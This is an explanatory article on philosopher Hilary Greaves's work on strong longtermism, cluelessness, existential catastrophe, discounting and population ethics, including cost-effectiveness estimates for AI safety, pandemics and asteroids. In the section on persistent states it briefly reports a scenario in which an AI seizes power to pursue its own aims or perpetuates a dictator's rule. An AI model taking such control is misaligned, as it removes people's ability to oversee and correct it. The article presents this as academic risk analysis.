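# Hilary Greaves on strong longtermism, cluelessness and global priorities

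## Greaves's career and the ideas her arguments use

Hilary Greaves (born 1978) is a British philosopher and a professor at the University of Oxford. Two questions connect her work in ethics: how much the far future should count in present decisions, and whether anyone can know enough about that future to act on it. She and the philosopher William MacAskill wrote the most cited academic defence of strong longtermism, the view that what matters most about our present actions is how they affect the far future. Her 2016 paper *Cluelessness* framed the debate over whether we can tell which actions do more good once we count all their effects. This uncertainty is a problem for strong longtermism, because an argument that the far future matters most is of little use to someone with no idea how to affect it. Greaves approaches both questions using probability and decision theory (the theory of rational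 choice under uncertainty), which she came to through physics.

### From physics to ethics

Greaves completed a first degree in physics and philosophy at Oxford in 2003 and a doctorate at Rutgers University in 2008. Her thesis was on spacetime symmetries and the CPT theorem. Roughly, the theorem is that the laws of quantum field theory keep their form if we swap matter for antimatter, reflect space as in a mirror and reverse the direction of time, all at once. Part of the difficulty is saying what "reversing time" means. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers' work, Greaves proposed a "geometric" conception of time reversal in addition to the two already in use.

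Her research on quantum mechanics is more closely related to her later work. On the many-worlds interpretation, a measurement with two possible outcomes splits the world into branches, and each outcome happens on some branch. Because both outcomes are certain to occur, it is hard to see what a probability of one half could mean. Greaves described her answer in an interview, *Philosopher Hilary Greaves on moral cluelessness, population ethics, probability within a multiverse* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). She asked what physicists need probability for, and concluded that they can do without a literal chance of one half. It is enough if a rational person deciding what to do should give half weight to what follows on each set of branches.

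She also worked in formal epistemology, which studies credences. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability, so someone who thinks there is a 30% chance of rain tomorrow has a credence of 0.3 in rain. Under conditionalization, the standard rule for revising credences, your new credence in a claim after learning some evidence E should equal your old credence in that claim given E. Most people in the field accept the rule, but they disagree about why it is rational. In 2006 Greaves and David Wallace offered a proof that conditionalization is rational if you want your credences to be as close to the truth as possible, because you would expect any other updating rule to leave them further from it.

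Greaves says she moved to ethics because practical questions, such as whether somebody's rationale for a policy made sense, had drawn her to philosophy in the first place. Writing the next article in philosophy of physics had begun to feel like ticking boxes. She told Wiblin that for two or three years during the change she avoided situations where people might ask what she was working on. Because she already had tenure, she was reluctant to recommend the same course to people who did not. The shift was gradual. *Hilary Greaves' home page* lists physics papers as late as 2014, and the run of ethics papers begins in 2015.

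Around then she was directing the project "Population Ethics: Theory and Practice" at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The Leverhulme Trust, a British research funder, paid for it. The project was running by July 2015, when the University of Oxford's job advertisement *Research Fellow in Philosophy* offered a post on it starting that October. Greaves was still its director in June 2016, when she spoke at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

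The project's subject was population axiology. An axiology is a theory of the good that ranks outcomes from better to worse and leaves open what anyone is obliged to do about them. A population axiology ranks outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. According to the project's website, Population Ethics, nobody can take a position on climate policy or healthcare priorities without assuming something controversial about the value of adding people to the world. Most such assumptions go unexamined. They matter a great deal to longtermism because almost all the people at stake do not exist yet.

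### The Global Priorities Institute

Greaves was the founding director of the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) at Oxford from 2017 to 2022, though the institute dates its founding to 2018. In December 2017 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours (2017) was still describing the efforts to set it up. Both organisations belonged to the effective altruism movement, whose members use evidence and reasoning to try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time.

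Greaves and her colleagues defined the field in *A research agenda for the Global Priorities Institute* (2020). Global priorities research covers the issues that arise in asking how to do the most good with limited resources. That question is open to many answers, including malaria nets. The 2019 version of the agenda, however, took what its authors called the "longtermism paradigm" as its organising idea, so the programme emphasised the far future from early on.

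In the 2018 interview, Greaves said she wanted the institute to produce two kinds of paper. Some would set out rigorously the arguments already current among effective altruists and open them to academic criticism. Others would tackle questions on which she and her colleagues were "quite radically" unsure. She wanted the first kind because lecturers build courses from existing literature, and there was hardly any on the questions these papers would address, so students met the ideas on websites or in the pub. She expected a more careful treatment to win people over. She also wanted moral philosophers to spend less time on whether anyone has a duty to do the most good, and more on what follows for a person who has already decided to try. In her view, such a person doesn't need to be a utilitarian, but only has to think that making the world better is worthwhile.

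The publication list in the Global Priorities Institute's *History of GPI* suggests that the institute was willing to publish criticism of its own side. It includes *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* and *High Risk, Low Reward*, both by David Thorstad, a philosopher on the institute's staff who became one of longtermism's leading critics.

In 2018 GPI had about four full-time researchers in philosophy and a smaller, part-time group in economics. Greaves thought the pressure to publish made working on unusual topics a greater career risk in economics than in philosophy. Her successor, Eva Vivalt, came from the University of Toronto. GPI closed at the end of July 2025. It reported that it had by then held 20 academic workshops and extended its research to psychology and the risks of artificial intelligence, and it expected other researchers to continue much of its work.

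Greaves also co-edited two collections of essays. *Effective Altruism: Philosophical Issues* (2019), edited with Theron Pummer, a former member of the population ethics project, collects philosophical essays on the movement's ideas, including a reprint of Toby Ord's essay on the moral case for cost-effectiveness in global health. *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited with Jacob Barrett and Thorstad, is 608 pages long and free to read. Its contributors ask whether we should accept longtermism, how far anyone can predict or control the distant future, which priorities would follow from longtermism, and how political and legal institutions would have to change. Greaves and MacAskill's defence of strong longtermism is the first essay after the introduction. Other chapters argue that there is no duty to make the future go best, or that reducing the risk of extinction is not uniquely cost-effective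 in standard population models.

### Expected value

The arguments in all this work compare options by their expected value: the average of an option's possible values, each weighted by its probability. Suppose one programme is sure to save 10 lives. A second will probably fail, but you have a credence of 0.2 that it will save 100. If each life saved counts as one unit of value, the second programme has an expected value of

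0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 0 = 20,

which is twice that of the first, even though it will most likely achieve nothing. The axiology supplies the 100 and the credence supplies the 0.2. Lower the credence to 0.05 and the expected value drops to 5, so the safe programme wins. Disputes about longtermism are often disputes about one of these two inputs. There is a further step from "this option has the higher expected value", an axiological claim, to "we ought to choose it", a deontic one, and some critics accept the first and reject the second.

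### What counts as an existential catastrophe

Longtermists often conclude that reducing existential risk, the risk of an existential catastrophe, should be among our top priorities. Greaves thought the term "existential catastrophe" needed more careful treatment, and she examined the candidate definitions in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023).

The obvious candidate is premature human extinction. It has to be premature because humanity will die out eventually whatever we do, if only because the universe will one day be unable to support life. The species as such doesn't matter either. If our descendants evolved into something else that was equally intelligent and sentient, that need not be bad. Greaves therefore reads "humanity" broadly, as intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth.

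Extinction is too narrow a definition of existential catastrophe, because humanity could survive and still lose most of what made its future worth protecting. A nuclear war or pandemic could leave a small population living at subsistence level, with advanced civilisation never returning. A totalitarian regime could use new technology to take permanent control of the world and keep most future people in misery. Greaves therefore uses premature extinction as a benchmark, and counts anything about as bad or worse as an existential catastrophe. This assumes that premature extinction would be enormously bad. Some theories of population ethics do not clearly imply that, and people who give great weight to suffering, or to the harm humans do to animals, may deny it. Greaves grants that they would need a different benchmark and leaves open what it should be.

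One could measure "about as bad" by what actually happens. On this actual-value definition, an existential catastrophe is any event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. The definition can include ordinary acts, because small acts have enormous and unforeseeable consequences. Suppose you help somebody across a road, which alters the timing of other people's days, and so which children they conceive. If one of the resulting people founds a permanent world dictatorship a century later, the definition counts your help as an existential catastrophe.

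Greaves calls this only "arguably a little strange". She points out that it would not commit us to spending anything on preventing such acts, since beforehand it was just as possible that *not* helping would lead to disaster. Counting only the harm contained in the event itself would exclude the case, but it would also exclude extinction, because most of what extinction destroys lies in the centuries afterwards. The more natural fix is to require that the loss be reasonably predictable, but then we may as well talk about expected value directly. Crossing the road doesn't change the expected value of the future, whereas a takeover by a dictatorship that will very probably last forever lowers it drastically, and an observer can say so before knowing whether the regime will fall.

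Her preferred definition is, roughly, an event that permanently destroys a large fraction of humanity's expected value. With V for value, C for the event in question and X for the immediate, painless extinction of humanity, the test for a large loss is

E(V) − E(V if C) > α × [E(V) − E(V if X)],

where α is the "large fraction". She suggests 90% but would also accept 50%. The word "permanently" is a separate condition, which rules out a horror that is vast but brief.

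Most earlier writers, including Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, had written of the loss of humanity's "potential". Greaves gives a counterexample to the idea that potential means the best future still possible. Suppose a global dictatorship takes over and has a 1% chance of being overthrown. The best possible future is as good as before, because the regime might still fall. But if the expected value of the future was 100 before the takeover, life under the regime is no better than extinction, at 0, and an overthrow would restore the full 100, then the expected value after the takeover is 0.01 × 100 = 1. That is a loss of 99%, so the takeover counts as a catastrophe on either choice of α. Greaves concludes that "potential", properly understood, means the same as expected value, and that the latter term is less confusing.

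The phrase "if C" in the formula raises a problem that Greaves knew from decision theory. Suppose the dictatorship cannot be overthrown, but its subjects only discover this later. If we simply conditionalize on the discovery, expected value collapses, and the discovery itself counts as an existential catastrophe. Intuitively, the catastrophe happened earlier, at the takeover. Newcomb's problem has the same gap between evidence and cause. A reliable predictor has put a million pounds in a closed box only if she foresaw that you would take that box alone and leave a visible thousand behind. Leaving the thousand is good evidence that the million is there, but does not cause it to be there. Greaves is a causal decision theorist, who would take both boxes, and her definition is causal too. It uses counterfactual imaging, which evaluates what would follow if the event occurred, with the past held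 fixed. Learning that the regime is secure does not make it more secure, so the discovery no longer counts as a catastrophe.

The probabilities in the definition are evidential, meaning that they measure how likely something is given the evidence a particular evaluator has at a particular time. Greaves considers using objective chances instead, of the kind John F. Kennedy had in mind when he put the odds of war in the Cuban Missile Crisis between one in three and even. She finds this needlessly complicated because it requires specifying which level of scientific description fixes the chances, though she admits the choice is close. With evidential probabilities, however, if the same evidence permits more than one rational set of credences, a claim such as "a takeover by unaligned AI would be an existential catastrophe" may be true on some of them and false on others.

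## The argument for strong longtermism and its numbers

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, compare the good we can do in the near future, roughly the next 100 years, with the good we can do in all the time after that. Their main thesis, axiological strong longtermism, has two clauses. In the most important decisions people face today:

1. every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future;
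2. every option that is close to the best overall does much more good in the far future than in the near future.

They consider how a society should spend money that isn't tied to any cause, how an individual should spend such money, and which career to choose. "Good" here means expected benefit compared with wasting the money or time.

### From the benefit ratio to the thesis

Both clauses depend on one premise, the benefit ratio. This is the premise that the most good we can do for the far future, without doing net harm in the near future, is many times the most good we can do for the near future.

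Suppose the best available near-future benefit is 1 and the best available far-future benefit is 100. The best option overall is then worth at least 100. If "close to the best" means at least 90% of the maximum, any such option is worth at least 90. At most 1 of that can come from the near future, so at least 89 comes from the far future. More generally, if the best far-future benefit is n times the best near-future benefit, any option within a fraction ε of the best overall has far-future benefits at least (1 − ε)n − 1 times its near-future benefits. With ε = 0.1, a ratio of 10 still gives a factor of 8.

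Greaves and MacAskill prove clause 1 only after removing options that do net harm in the near future. Without this restriction, the options could include one that does 500 units of good in the far future and 450 units of harm in the near future. That option would be poor overall, but it would raise the far-future maximum to 500, and 89 is far below that.

In 2019, Greaves and MacAskill defended a broader thesis in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. It covered a "wide class" of decisions, and they described short-run effects as "little more than tie-breakers". By 2021 they had narrowed the class to the most important decisions, added the second clause and turned an informal argument into the proof above. The argument appeared as a book chapter in 2025 in the collection Greaves and colleagues edited.

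### Bednets and the number of future lives

To apply the premise, we need an estimate of how much good money can do in the near future. Greaves and MacAskill use insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life in malarial regions for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They accept that a more speculative project might do better. They also leave out work to help farmed animals, which might be more cost-effective but would require comparing welfare across species.

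For the far future, they need the expected number of people still to come. If humanity lasts another million years on Earth, with 10 billion lives per century, there will be 10¹⁴ (a hundred trillion). Settling the solar system could raise the number to 10²⁷, and filling the Milky Way with digital minds could raise it to 10⁴⁵. These numbers are so far apart that the largest future you consider at all plausible largely determines the expected number. For example, biological humans filling the Milky Way would mean 10³⁶ lives, so a credence of 0.01% in that future alone adds 10³² expected lives.

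Their main estimate is 10²⁴, which they consider the least that anyone could reasonably expect. Because this makes the case depend on tiny credences in speculative futures, they repeat each calculation with a low estimate of 10¹⁸ and a restricted estimate of 10¹⁴, for which they set the credence in space settlement and digital minds to zero. In a shorter essay, *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) also reach 10¹⁴, but from a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts the billion years for which the Earth stays habitable.

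### Why the effects might not wash out

A vast future matters to our decisions only if we can predictably affect it. Greaves and MacAskill use the term "washing-out hypothesis" for the claim that the expected difference between two options shrinks so fast over time that near-future effects outweigh far-future ones. They accept this for some decisions but deny it for a society's spending, because the world can enter persistent states, which last for an extremely long time.

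Greaves and colleagues use the analogy of a golf ball on a windy putting green. The ball rolls unpredictably until it drops into a hole and stays there. If we can make it more likely to drop into one hole than another, we can predict a lasting effect even if we can't forecast the wind.

Human extinction is the clearest example, and human survival is another, though less secure. Rule by artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, could be a third. Greaves and MacAskill describe two ways this could happen. An AI might seize power to pursue its own aims, or an authoritarian leader might use AI to take over the world and then hand control to an AI successor with the same ideology. Software can be copied indefinitely, so neither regime would have to end when a ruler dies. A huge population might live under either, so this case depends less on totalism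 than the case for preventing extinction does.

Greaves and MacAskill add that even if no project for the far future now looks better than distributing bednets, society could pay for research to find one, or invest the money until an opportunity arises. Someone who rejects the argument because effects wash out must therefore be nearly certain that there is no good opportunity now, that research would not uncover one, and that none will turn up later.

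### The estimates for AI, pandemics and asteroids

Greaves and MacAskill put the chance of an AI-driven catastrophe at least as bad as extinction, over the coming century, at 0.1%. They estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent 1% of these catastrophes. The spending therefore reduces the risk by

0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001,

or one in 100,000. A billion dollars is ten million lots of $100, so each $100 buys a reduction of 10⁻¹². Multiplying by the number of lives at stake gives a trillion lives on the main estimate, a million on the low one and 100 on the restricted one.

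| Expected lives saved per $100 | Main (10²⁴) | Low (10¹⁸) | Restricted (10¹⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Further asteroid detection | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Bednets (near-future benefits only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

The asteroid figures have the firmest evidence. By 2012 NASA's Spaceguard Survey had spent $71 million and tracked over 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across. On the paper's assumptions, the survey saved 0.05 lives per $100 even on the restricted estimate, twice as many as bednets save. That opportunity is no longer available, as the remaining chance that an asteroid of 10 kilometres or more will hit us in the next 100 years is about 1 in 150 million, and finding the last of them might cost $1.2 billion.

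For pandemics, Greaves and MacAskill use work by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie (2017), whose three methods put the risk of an extinction-level pandemic this century between 1 in 600,000 and 1 in 50. They average the two lower results to get 1 in 22,000, and assume that spending $250 billion on health systems would cut this risk by 1%. This makes the spending slightly less cost-effective than bednets on the restricted estimate. That result may be too pessimistic, since $250 billion is at the top of the range of likely costs and the money would also improve health systems in other ways.

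On the restricted estimate, AI safety is the only opportunity of the three still open that beats bednets, and it also has the weakest evidence. Greaves and MacAskill say that no hard quantitative evidence guides the figure. Of its two inputs, the 0.1% risk is better supported and looks cautious beside the surveys they cite. In a study by Katja Grace and colleagues (2018), 352 AI researchers gave a median risk of 5%, as did participants at an earlier conference on global catastrophic risks. The claim that $1 billion would prevent 1% of catastrophes is Greaves and MacAskill's own judgement, with no survey behind it. In 2019 they had simply supposed that $1 billion would lower the risk by 0.001%, and the later calculation gives the same number.

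They also relied on AI safety being neglected. In 2020 the only major foundation they could name with a focus on it was Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, which spent under $30 million a year on it. They described the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind as small. All this predates the AI boom that followed ChatGPT. Neglect matters because their estimate is for additional spending, which does less good as funding grows and the best opportunities are taken. But on the restricted estimate AI safety beats bednets by 4,000 to 1, so growth in funding alone would have to make the next dollar 4,000 times less useful to reverse the ranking. They say they would not be sure that strong longtermism was true if 10% of the world's income already went to the best work of this kind.

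Those numbers also make AI risk a priority for individuals choosing a career. Greaves and MacAskill imagine a graduate, Adam, who can train as a development economist or as an AI safety researcher. They think AI safety is the better choice in expectation, for much the same reasons that it is for a donor.

### Continuing risk and a shorter future

David Thorstad's main objection is to the number of future lives. He argues in *High risk, low reward* that high existential risk is a reason to think reducing it is not enormously valuable, though people who think the risk is high usually conclude the opposite. If risk stays high in later centuries, humanity will probably not last long even if it survives this one.

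Here is an illustration, with numbers that are not Thorstad's. Suppose humanity faces a 10% risk of extinction every century, and 10 billion people live in each century it gets through. If it survives this century, the expected number of further centuries is

0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 9,

which comes to 9 × 10¹⁰ lives. Multiply by the 10⁻¹² reduction from the AI estimate, and $100 saves about 0.09 lives. That is still more than three times the figure for bednets, but it is only about a thousandth of the 100 lives on the restricted estimate.

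Someone who puts the total risk at 10% may think 0.1% is too low for AI. If AI accounts for half the total, and $1 billion still prevents 1% of AI catastrophes, the figure rises to 4.5 lives. But the most that could be gained by removing all of this century's risk is 10 percentage points of survival probability, which is worth 9 billion lives, slightly less than one century's population. That maximum falls to 8 billion if the risk is 20% in every century.

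Thorstad thinks longtermists' best response is the "time of perils" hypothesis, on which today's high risk is temporary and humanity will soon be very safe. He doubts that the evidence supports it. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, he adds that leading models mishandle cumulative risk, background risk and population dynamics, and so overstate the value of reducing risk by many orders of magnitude.

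*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* replies that his conclusion requires near-certainty that risk will never fall close to zero. Even a 1% credence in a future of 10¹⁴ lives contributes 10¹² expected lives, which brings the AI figure back up to 1 life per $100. Another reply, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of lasting a billion years.

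This reply seems right, but it limits what the restricted estimate achieves. That estimate was meant to keep the case from depending on small credences in very large futures. If risk stays high in most of the futures we can foresee, the case again depends on the futures in which it doesn't, although a credence of 1% is not tiny.

Christian Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023) models how predictability fades over time. Suppose we steer the world into a better persistent state. Each year afterwards, an unrelated event, such as a later catastrophe, has some probability r of cancelling the difference we made. The chance that the difference lasts t years is then e^(−rt). If civilisation stays the same size, the total expected benefit is proportional to 1/r, so with r at 0.1% a year our action is worth about 1,000 years of benefit. If civilisation spreads through space and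 its population grows with the cube of time, the benefit is proportional to 1/r⁴, so halving r multiplies it by 16. Tarsney found that the case for longtermism looks robust for anyone who simply maximises expected value, but that on some prominent views about the future it depends heavily on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs.

### Fanaticism

Many people distrust expected value in these cases. Suppose you can either save a thousand lives for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a million lives in expectation, a thousand times as many as the safe option. But if you take it, a thousand people will almost certainly die without anyone being saved. Fanaticism is the view that a big enough prize makes such a gamble better, however tiny the chance of winning. Greaves and MacAskill regard reliance on fanaticism as one of the most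 plausible reasons their argument might fail.

Fanaticism is hard to give up, though. Beckstead and Teruji Thomas (2020) imagine a series of gambles that starts with a certain, modest benefit and ends with a minute chance of an enormous one. Each gamble offers a slightly lower chance of a much better prize than the one before. If you think each gamble is better than the last, and your preferences are transitive (if C beats B and B beats A, then C beats A), you end up preferring the minute chance. To avoid this, you must hold that, at some point in the series, *no* prize, however large, would make up for a slightly smaller chance of winning. Beckstead and Thomas call this "timidity" and show that it leads to extreme risk aversion in some cases and makes the ranking of your options depend on things you cannot affect.

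Greaves and MacAskill also doubt that the probabilities are small enough to raise the problem of fanaticism, at least for a society. On their figures, spending $1 billion would have a one-in-100,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe. People don't consider it fanatical to wear a helmet on a 35-mile bike ride, which carries only about a one-in-a-million risk of death.

At the same rate, a single donor giving $10,000 has only a one-in-ten-billion chance of averting the catastrophe, and it is hard to find everyday decisions that depend on odds that small. The nearest example Greaves and MacAskill offer is wearing a seat belt on a one-mile drive, which might cut the risk of death by one in a billion, and they concede that this may not be why people wear one. Accepting the argument for society but rejecting it for individual donors has an awkward result. A hundred thousand donors giving $10,000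 each would provide the full $1 billion, yet each could refuse because her own chance of success is too small. Greaves and MacAskill are tentatively inclined to trust our intuitions about what society should do and to distrust our intuitions about very small probabilities.

### Minimal and expansive longtermism

Even if the numbers are right, they may not justify everything people take longtermism to imply. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney (2023) accept the premises for the sake of argument and ask how much follows. Minimal longtermism is the view that, for the sake of the far future, it is extremely important that philanthropists, talented people choosing careers and some policymakers direct significantly more resources to existential risks from technology, such as AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear weapons. Expansive longtermism recommends a wider range of actions,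 applies to more decisions and would redirect a larger share of resources.

They find few other kinds of action that clearly belong on the list. Extinction is permanent, whereas most other plans for the far future depend on long and speculative chains of cause and effect. If humanity stays on Earth, faster economic growth may only bring us sooner to a plateau in welfare that we would have reached anyway. Many people already try to improve moral values, and they have been pushing in different directions for thousands of years. Investing money for future philanthropists and promoting space settlement look more promising to them. But they point out that if reducing technological risk turned out to be the only thing that worked, saying so would be more informative than talking about "the far future".

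Strong longtermism also applies to a narrower range of decisions than it may seem. A transport minister cannot give the transport budget to AI safety researchers, and everyday choices, such as what to eat for breakfast, do not include options like a nuclear treaty. Greaves and Tarsney consider a "many levers" argument for the expansive view. According to this argument, nearly every choice slightly affects something that matters in the long run, such as economic growth, and with enough future lives at stake a slight effect might outweigh everything else. They find this suggestive but inconclusive, because the effect may shrink at every step until ordinary near-future benefits outweigh it. Thorstad also argued for a narrow range in *The scope of longtermism* (2021), claiming that options with large enough expected effects on the far future are rare.

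The share of resources depends on how quickly returns diminish. Greaves and Tarsney use a simple model in which the world spends about $1 billion a year on existential risk and each further dollar does less good in proportion to the total already spent. If a dollar spent on reducing risk now does 10 times as much good as a dollar given to the world's poorest people, the best level of spending is about 0.25% of the world's income. If it does 10,000 times as much good, the best level is about 71%. Longtermists' views seem to them to span this range. They conclude that expansive longtermism may be true, but the standard argument directly supports only the minimal form, and the arguments for going further are much more speculative.

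## Which moral views support the argument

For simplicity, Greaves and MacAskill assume total utilitarianism in their figures for AI, pandemics and asteroids. They give a life the same value whenever someone lives it, and they count the absence of people who would otherwise have existed as a loss. They then ask what happens without these assumptions. Some changes seem to help their case. Risk-averse people have extra reason to guard against catastrophes, and Greaves and MacAskill say much the same of prioritarians, who give more weight to benefits for the worse off. But discounting future welfare at even a modest rate would defeat the argument.

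### Discounting

Economists discount future benefits for two reasons, which Greaves (2017), in *Discounting for Public Policy*, separates with the Ramsey equation:

r = δ + ηg.

Here r is the discount rate on consumption (the goods and services people use), g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η measures how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If people a century from now are richer than we are, an extra £100 will add less to their welfare than to ours, and the term ηg accounts for this. If they are poorer, ηg is negative and an extra £100 counts for more if it goes to them. The other term, δ, is pure time preference, which gives their welfare less weight only because it comes later.

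Greaves traces almost all of the disagreement between Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus about cutting emissions to their discount rates, which were 1.4% a year for Stern and 5% for Nordhaus. According to her *Discounting for climate change*, an earlier version of the survey, Stern set δ at 0.1%, to allow for the chance of extinction, and Nordhaus set it at 1%. Most of the gap between their rates therefore comes from ηg. Tarsney (2017), in *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?*, doubts that either reason for discounting works well over such long periods.

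Greaves and MacAskill count lives, not pounds, so growth gives them no reason to discount. Pure time preference would. At 1% a year, welfare 500 years from now has a weight of

e^(−0.01 × 500) = e^(−5) ≈ 0.007,

so one death today counts for as much as about 150 deaths then. Suppose 10 billion people live in every century, forever. Everyone who lives more than 100 years from now then counts, in total, for about 3.7 billion present lives. Multiply by the 10⁻¹² reduction in risk that $100 buys on the AI estimate, and the far-future benefit is about 0.004 lives, a seventh of what bednets achieve. With an AI risk of 5% instead of 0.1%, the figure rises to 0.18 and beats bednets. But if the catastrophe would otherwise come soon, the same $100 also saves about 0.32 discounted lives within the next century. AI safety would still be a good cause, though mostly for the sake of the near future.

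The basic argument against pure time preference is that, from an impartial view, curing someone's headache is equally valuable whatever year it happens in. In an example from Greaves and colleagues, you can save either one person from torture in ten years' time or two people from torture in a hundred years. It seems clear that you should save the two, but a 1% annual rate of pure time preference favours saving the one, because it gives that person a weight of 0.90 and the two a combined weight of 0.74.

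Greaves's survey adds two less obvious arguments against discounting future well-being at a positive rate, δ. First, suppose Sarah could live in this century or the next, and her life would go slightly better in the next. A positive δ can make the later life the worse outcome, even though it is better for Sarah and no different for anyone else. Second, if δ also applies to the past, deaths long ago were worse than deaths today, which is absurd. If it applies only to the future, people can make choices they know they will regret. Greaves imagines Ben, who discounts future pleasures by 60% a day but past ones not at all. On Monday he chooses one doughnut on Tuesday over two on Wednesday, knowing that by Wednesday he will wish he had waited. She grants that foreseeable regret is a milder problem than making a plan you know you will try to reverse.

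Kenneth Arrow argued that morality lets us favour our own generation, much as it lets us favour friends and family. He also calculated that, on seemingly plausible assumptions, impartiality would require us to save over two-thirds of our income for people who will be richer than we are. Tyler Cowen, Derek Parfit and others replied that such a demand is an objection to a duty to maximise the good, since one can think future welfare just as valuable as present welfare and still deny that we must give up most of our income for it.

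A more technical worry is that if the future is infinite, undiscounted welfare may have no well-defined total. But as Partha Dasgupta pointed out, any positive discount rate solves that problem, even 10⁻¹⁰⁰% a year, and a rate that small would not affect the case for longtermism. A democratic argument for discounting is that governments should respect people's preferences, and people do discount future welfare. That might determine what a government may do, but it is no reason to think that later welfare is worth less.

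Greaves and MacAskill report a near-consensus among moral philosophers that the rate of pure time preference should be zero. They say economists are more divided, citing a survey in which 38% of specialists in discounting supported a zero rate.

### Totalism and its rivals

Totalism implies what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that for any population, however large and happy, there is a better one in which every life is barely worth living. For example, ten billion people with a welfare of 100 each have a total welfare of one trillion, while ten trillion people with a welfare of only 0.2 each have a total of two trillion. Many people reject totalism for this reason, but Greaves, in *Population axiology*, finds serious faults in every alternative.

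Averagism ranks outcomes by average welfare. It avoids the repugnant conclusion but implies the "sadistic conclusion", that adding people whose lives are bad for them can be better than adding people whose lives are good. In a population of 100 people with welfare 10, adding one person at −10 lowers the average to about 9.8, whereas adding 50 people at 5 lowers it to about 8.3. Averagism therefore ranks adding the one person with a bad life above adding the 50 with good lives.

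Variable value theories resemble totalism when the population is small and averagism when it is large, and the usual version also implies the sadistic conclusion. Theodore Sider constructed one that avoids both the repugnant and sadistic conclusions, but it gives the most weight to the best off. If Jim has 100 units of welfare and Bob has 20, then on his theory moving 40 units from Jim to Bob makes things worse.

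Critical-level theories subtract a fixed amount, α, from each person's welfare before adding up, so a new life improves the world only if its welfare is above α. This blocks the repugnant conclusion as stated, but a vast population of lives barely above α can still outrank a smaller and much happier one. Raising α makes that easier to accept, but then more of the lives that are worth living count as making the world worse.

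Several philosophers have proved that no population axiology can satisfy certain short lists of attractive principles, so these failures don't come from a lack of ingenuity. Every list includes avoiding the repugnant conclusion, or something close to it, so none of the theorems rules out an axiology that accepts it. *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology* (Budolfson and Spears, 2022) likewise starts from proofs that avoiding the conclusion means giving up other attractive principles. Greaves concludes that choosing an axiology seems to mean choosing which intuition you are least unwilling to give up.

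In her talk *Repugnant Interventions*, Greaves told her audience that their choice of population theory might radically change where they should donate. On totalism, extinction is a disaster because it prevents so many good lives. On averagism, the loss may be slight, though further generations would keep raising the average if living standards stay above the historical average.

### If extinction is worse for nobody

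Person-affecting views challenge the case for preventing extinction more directly. Jan Narveson gave the intuition behind them its best-known form, that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. If humanity dies out, the people who would have lived later never exist, so extinction is not worse for any of them. On these views, the deaths of people alive at the time are still terrible, but most of the lives in Greaves and MacAskill's calculations no longer count.

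This is hard to turn into a theory. Suppose that adding a person leaves the world exactly as good as before. Then adding her with a welfare of 5 must be as good as adding her with a welfare of 100, but the second is obviously better. A theory that instead counts only people who already exist implies that a future in which everyone is blissful and one in which everyone is in agony are equally good, if nobody in either is alive yet.

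Greaves and MacAskill respond to person-affecting views without trying to refute them, by pointing to the risk of lasting rule by AI. In that case a large population exists either way, perhaps of AIs with moral status or of a dictator's human followers. Making those lives go better improves the future without relying on the value of creating additional people. This response also works for pessimists who expect the future to be bad on balance and so see no gain in prolonging it.

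Person-affecting views have difficulty here because the better future would contain different people from the worse one. "Wide" versions handle this by matching the members of one population with members of the other and comparing them pair by pair. On David Heyd's view, outcomes whose populations are not identical are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. On Ralf Bader's version, outcomes are incomparable whenever their populations differ in size. Greaves and MacAskill reject Heyd's and Bader's views as implausible, and Greaves gives the reason in her survey. If one additional birth would turn everyone else's life from bliss to hell, the world without that birth is clearly better, yet both views imply that the two worlds are incomparable.

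That seems a good reason to reject incomparability on this scale, but it doesn't settle how much AI safety is worth on the other person-affecting views. The 0.1% risk covers every AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction. Greaves and MacAskill do not say how much of that risk consists of outcomes with a large surviving population, so someone with a person-affecting view has to estimate that share before using their figure. If the share were a tenth, the 100 lives per $100 on the restricted estimate would fall to 10, still far more than bednets save.

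### Uncertainty between moral theories

Few people are certain of any population axiology. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, examine the proposal that we should treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts and choose the option with the highest expected moral value, weighting each theory by our credence in it. The obvious alternative, following the theory we find most probable, could lead us to choose an option we are 90% sure is much worse if our credence in that theory is only 10%.

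Suppose you have a credence of 1% in totalism and 99% in averagism, and one unit of value on either theory counts the same. You can double a population of n people, but average welfare will fall from 10 to 9. The total rises from 10n to 18n, a gain of 8n, while the average falls by 1. The change in expected moral value is

0.01 × 8n − 0.99 × 1 = 0.08n − 0.99,

which is positive once n is above 12.375. With 13 people or more, you should therefore double the population, although you are 99% sure that this makes things worse.

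Greaves and Ord show that this happens in a wide range of cases. As the number of people at stake grows, the amount at stake on totalism grows without limit, while on most rival theories the case for the other option stays within a fixed bound. Strictly, the dominant theory is a critical-level theory whose α is an average, weighted by your credences, of those you find possible. (Totalism is the special case in which α is zero.)

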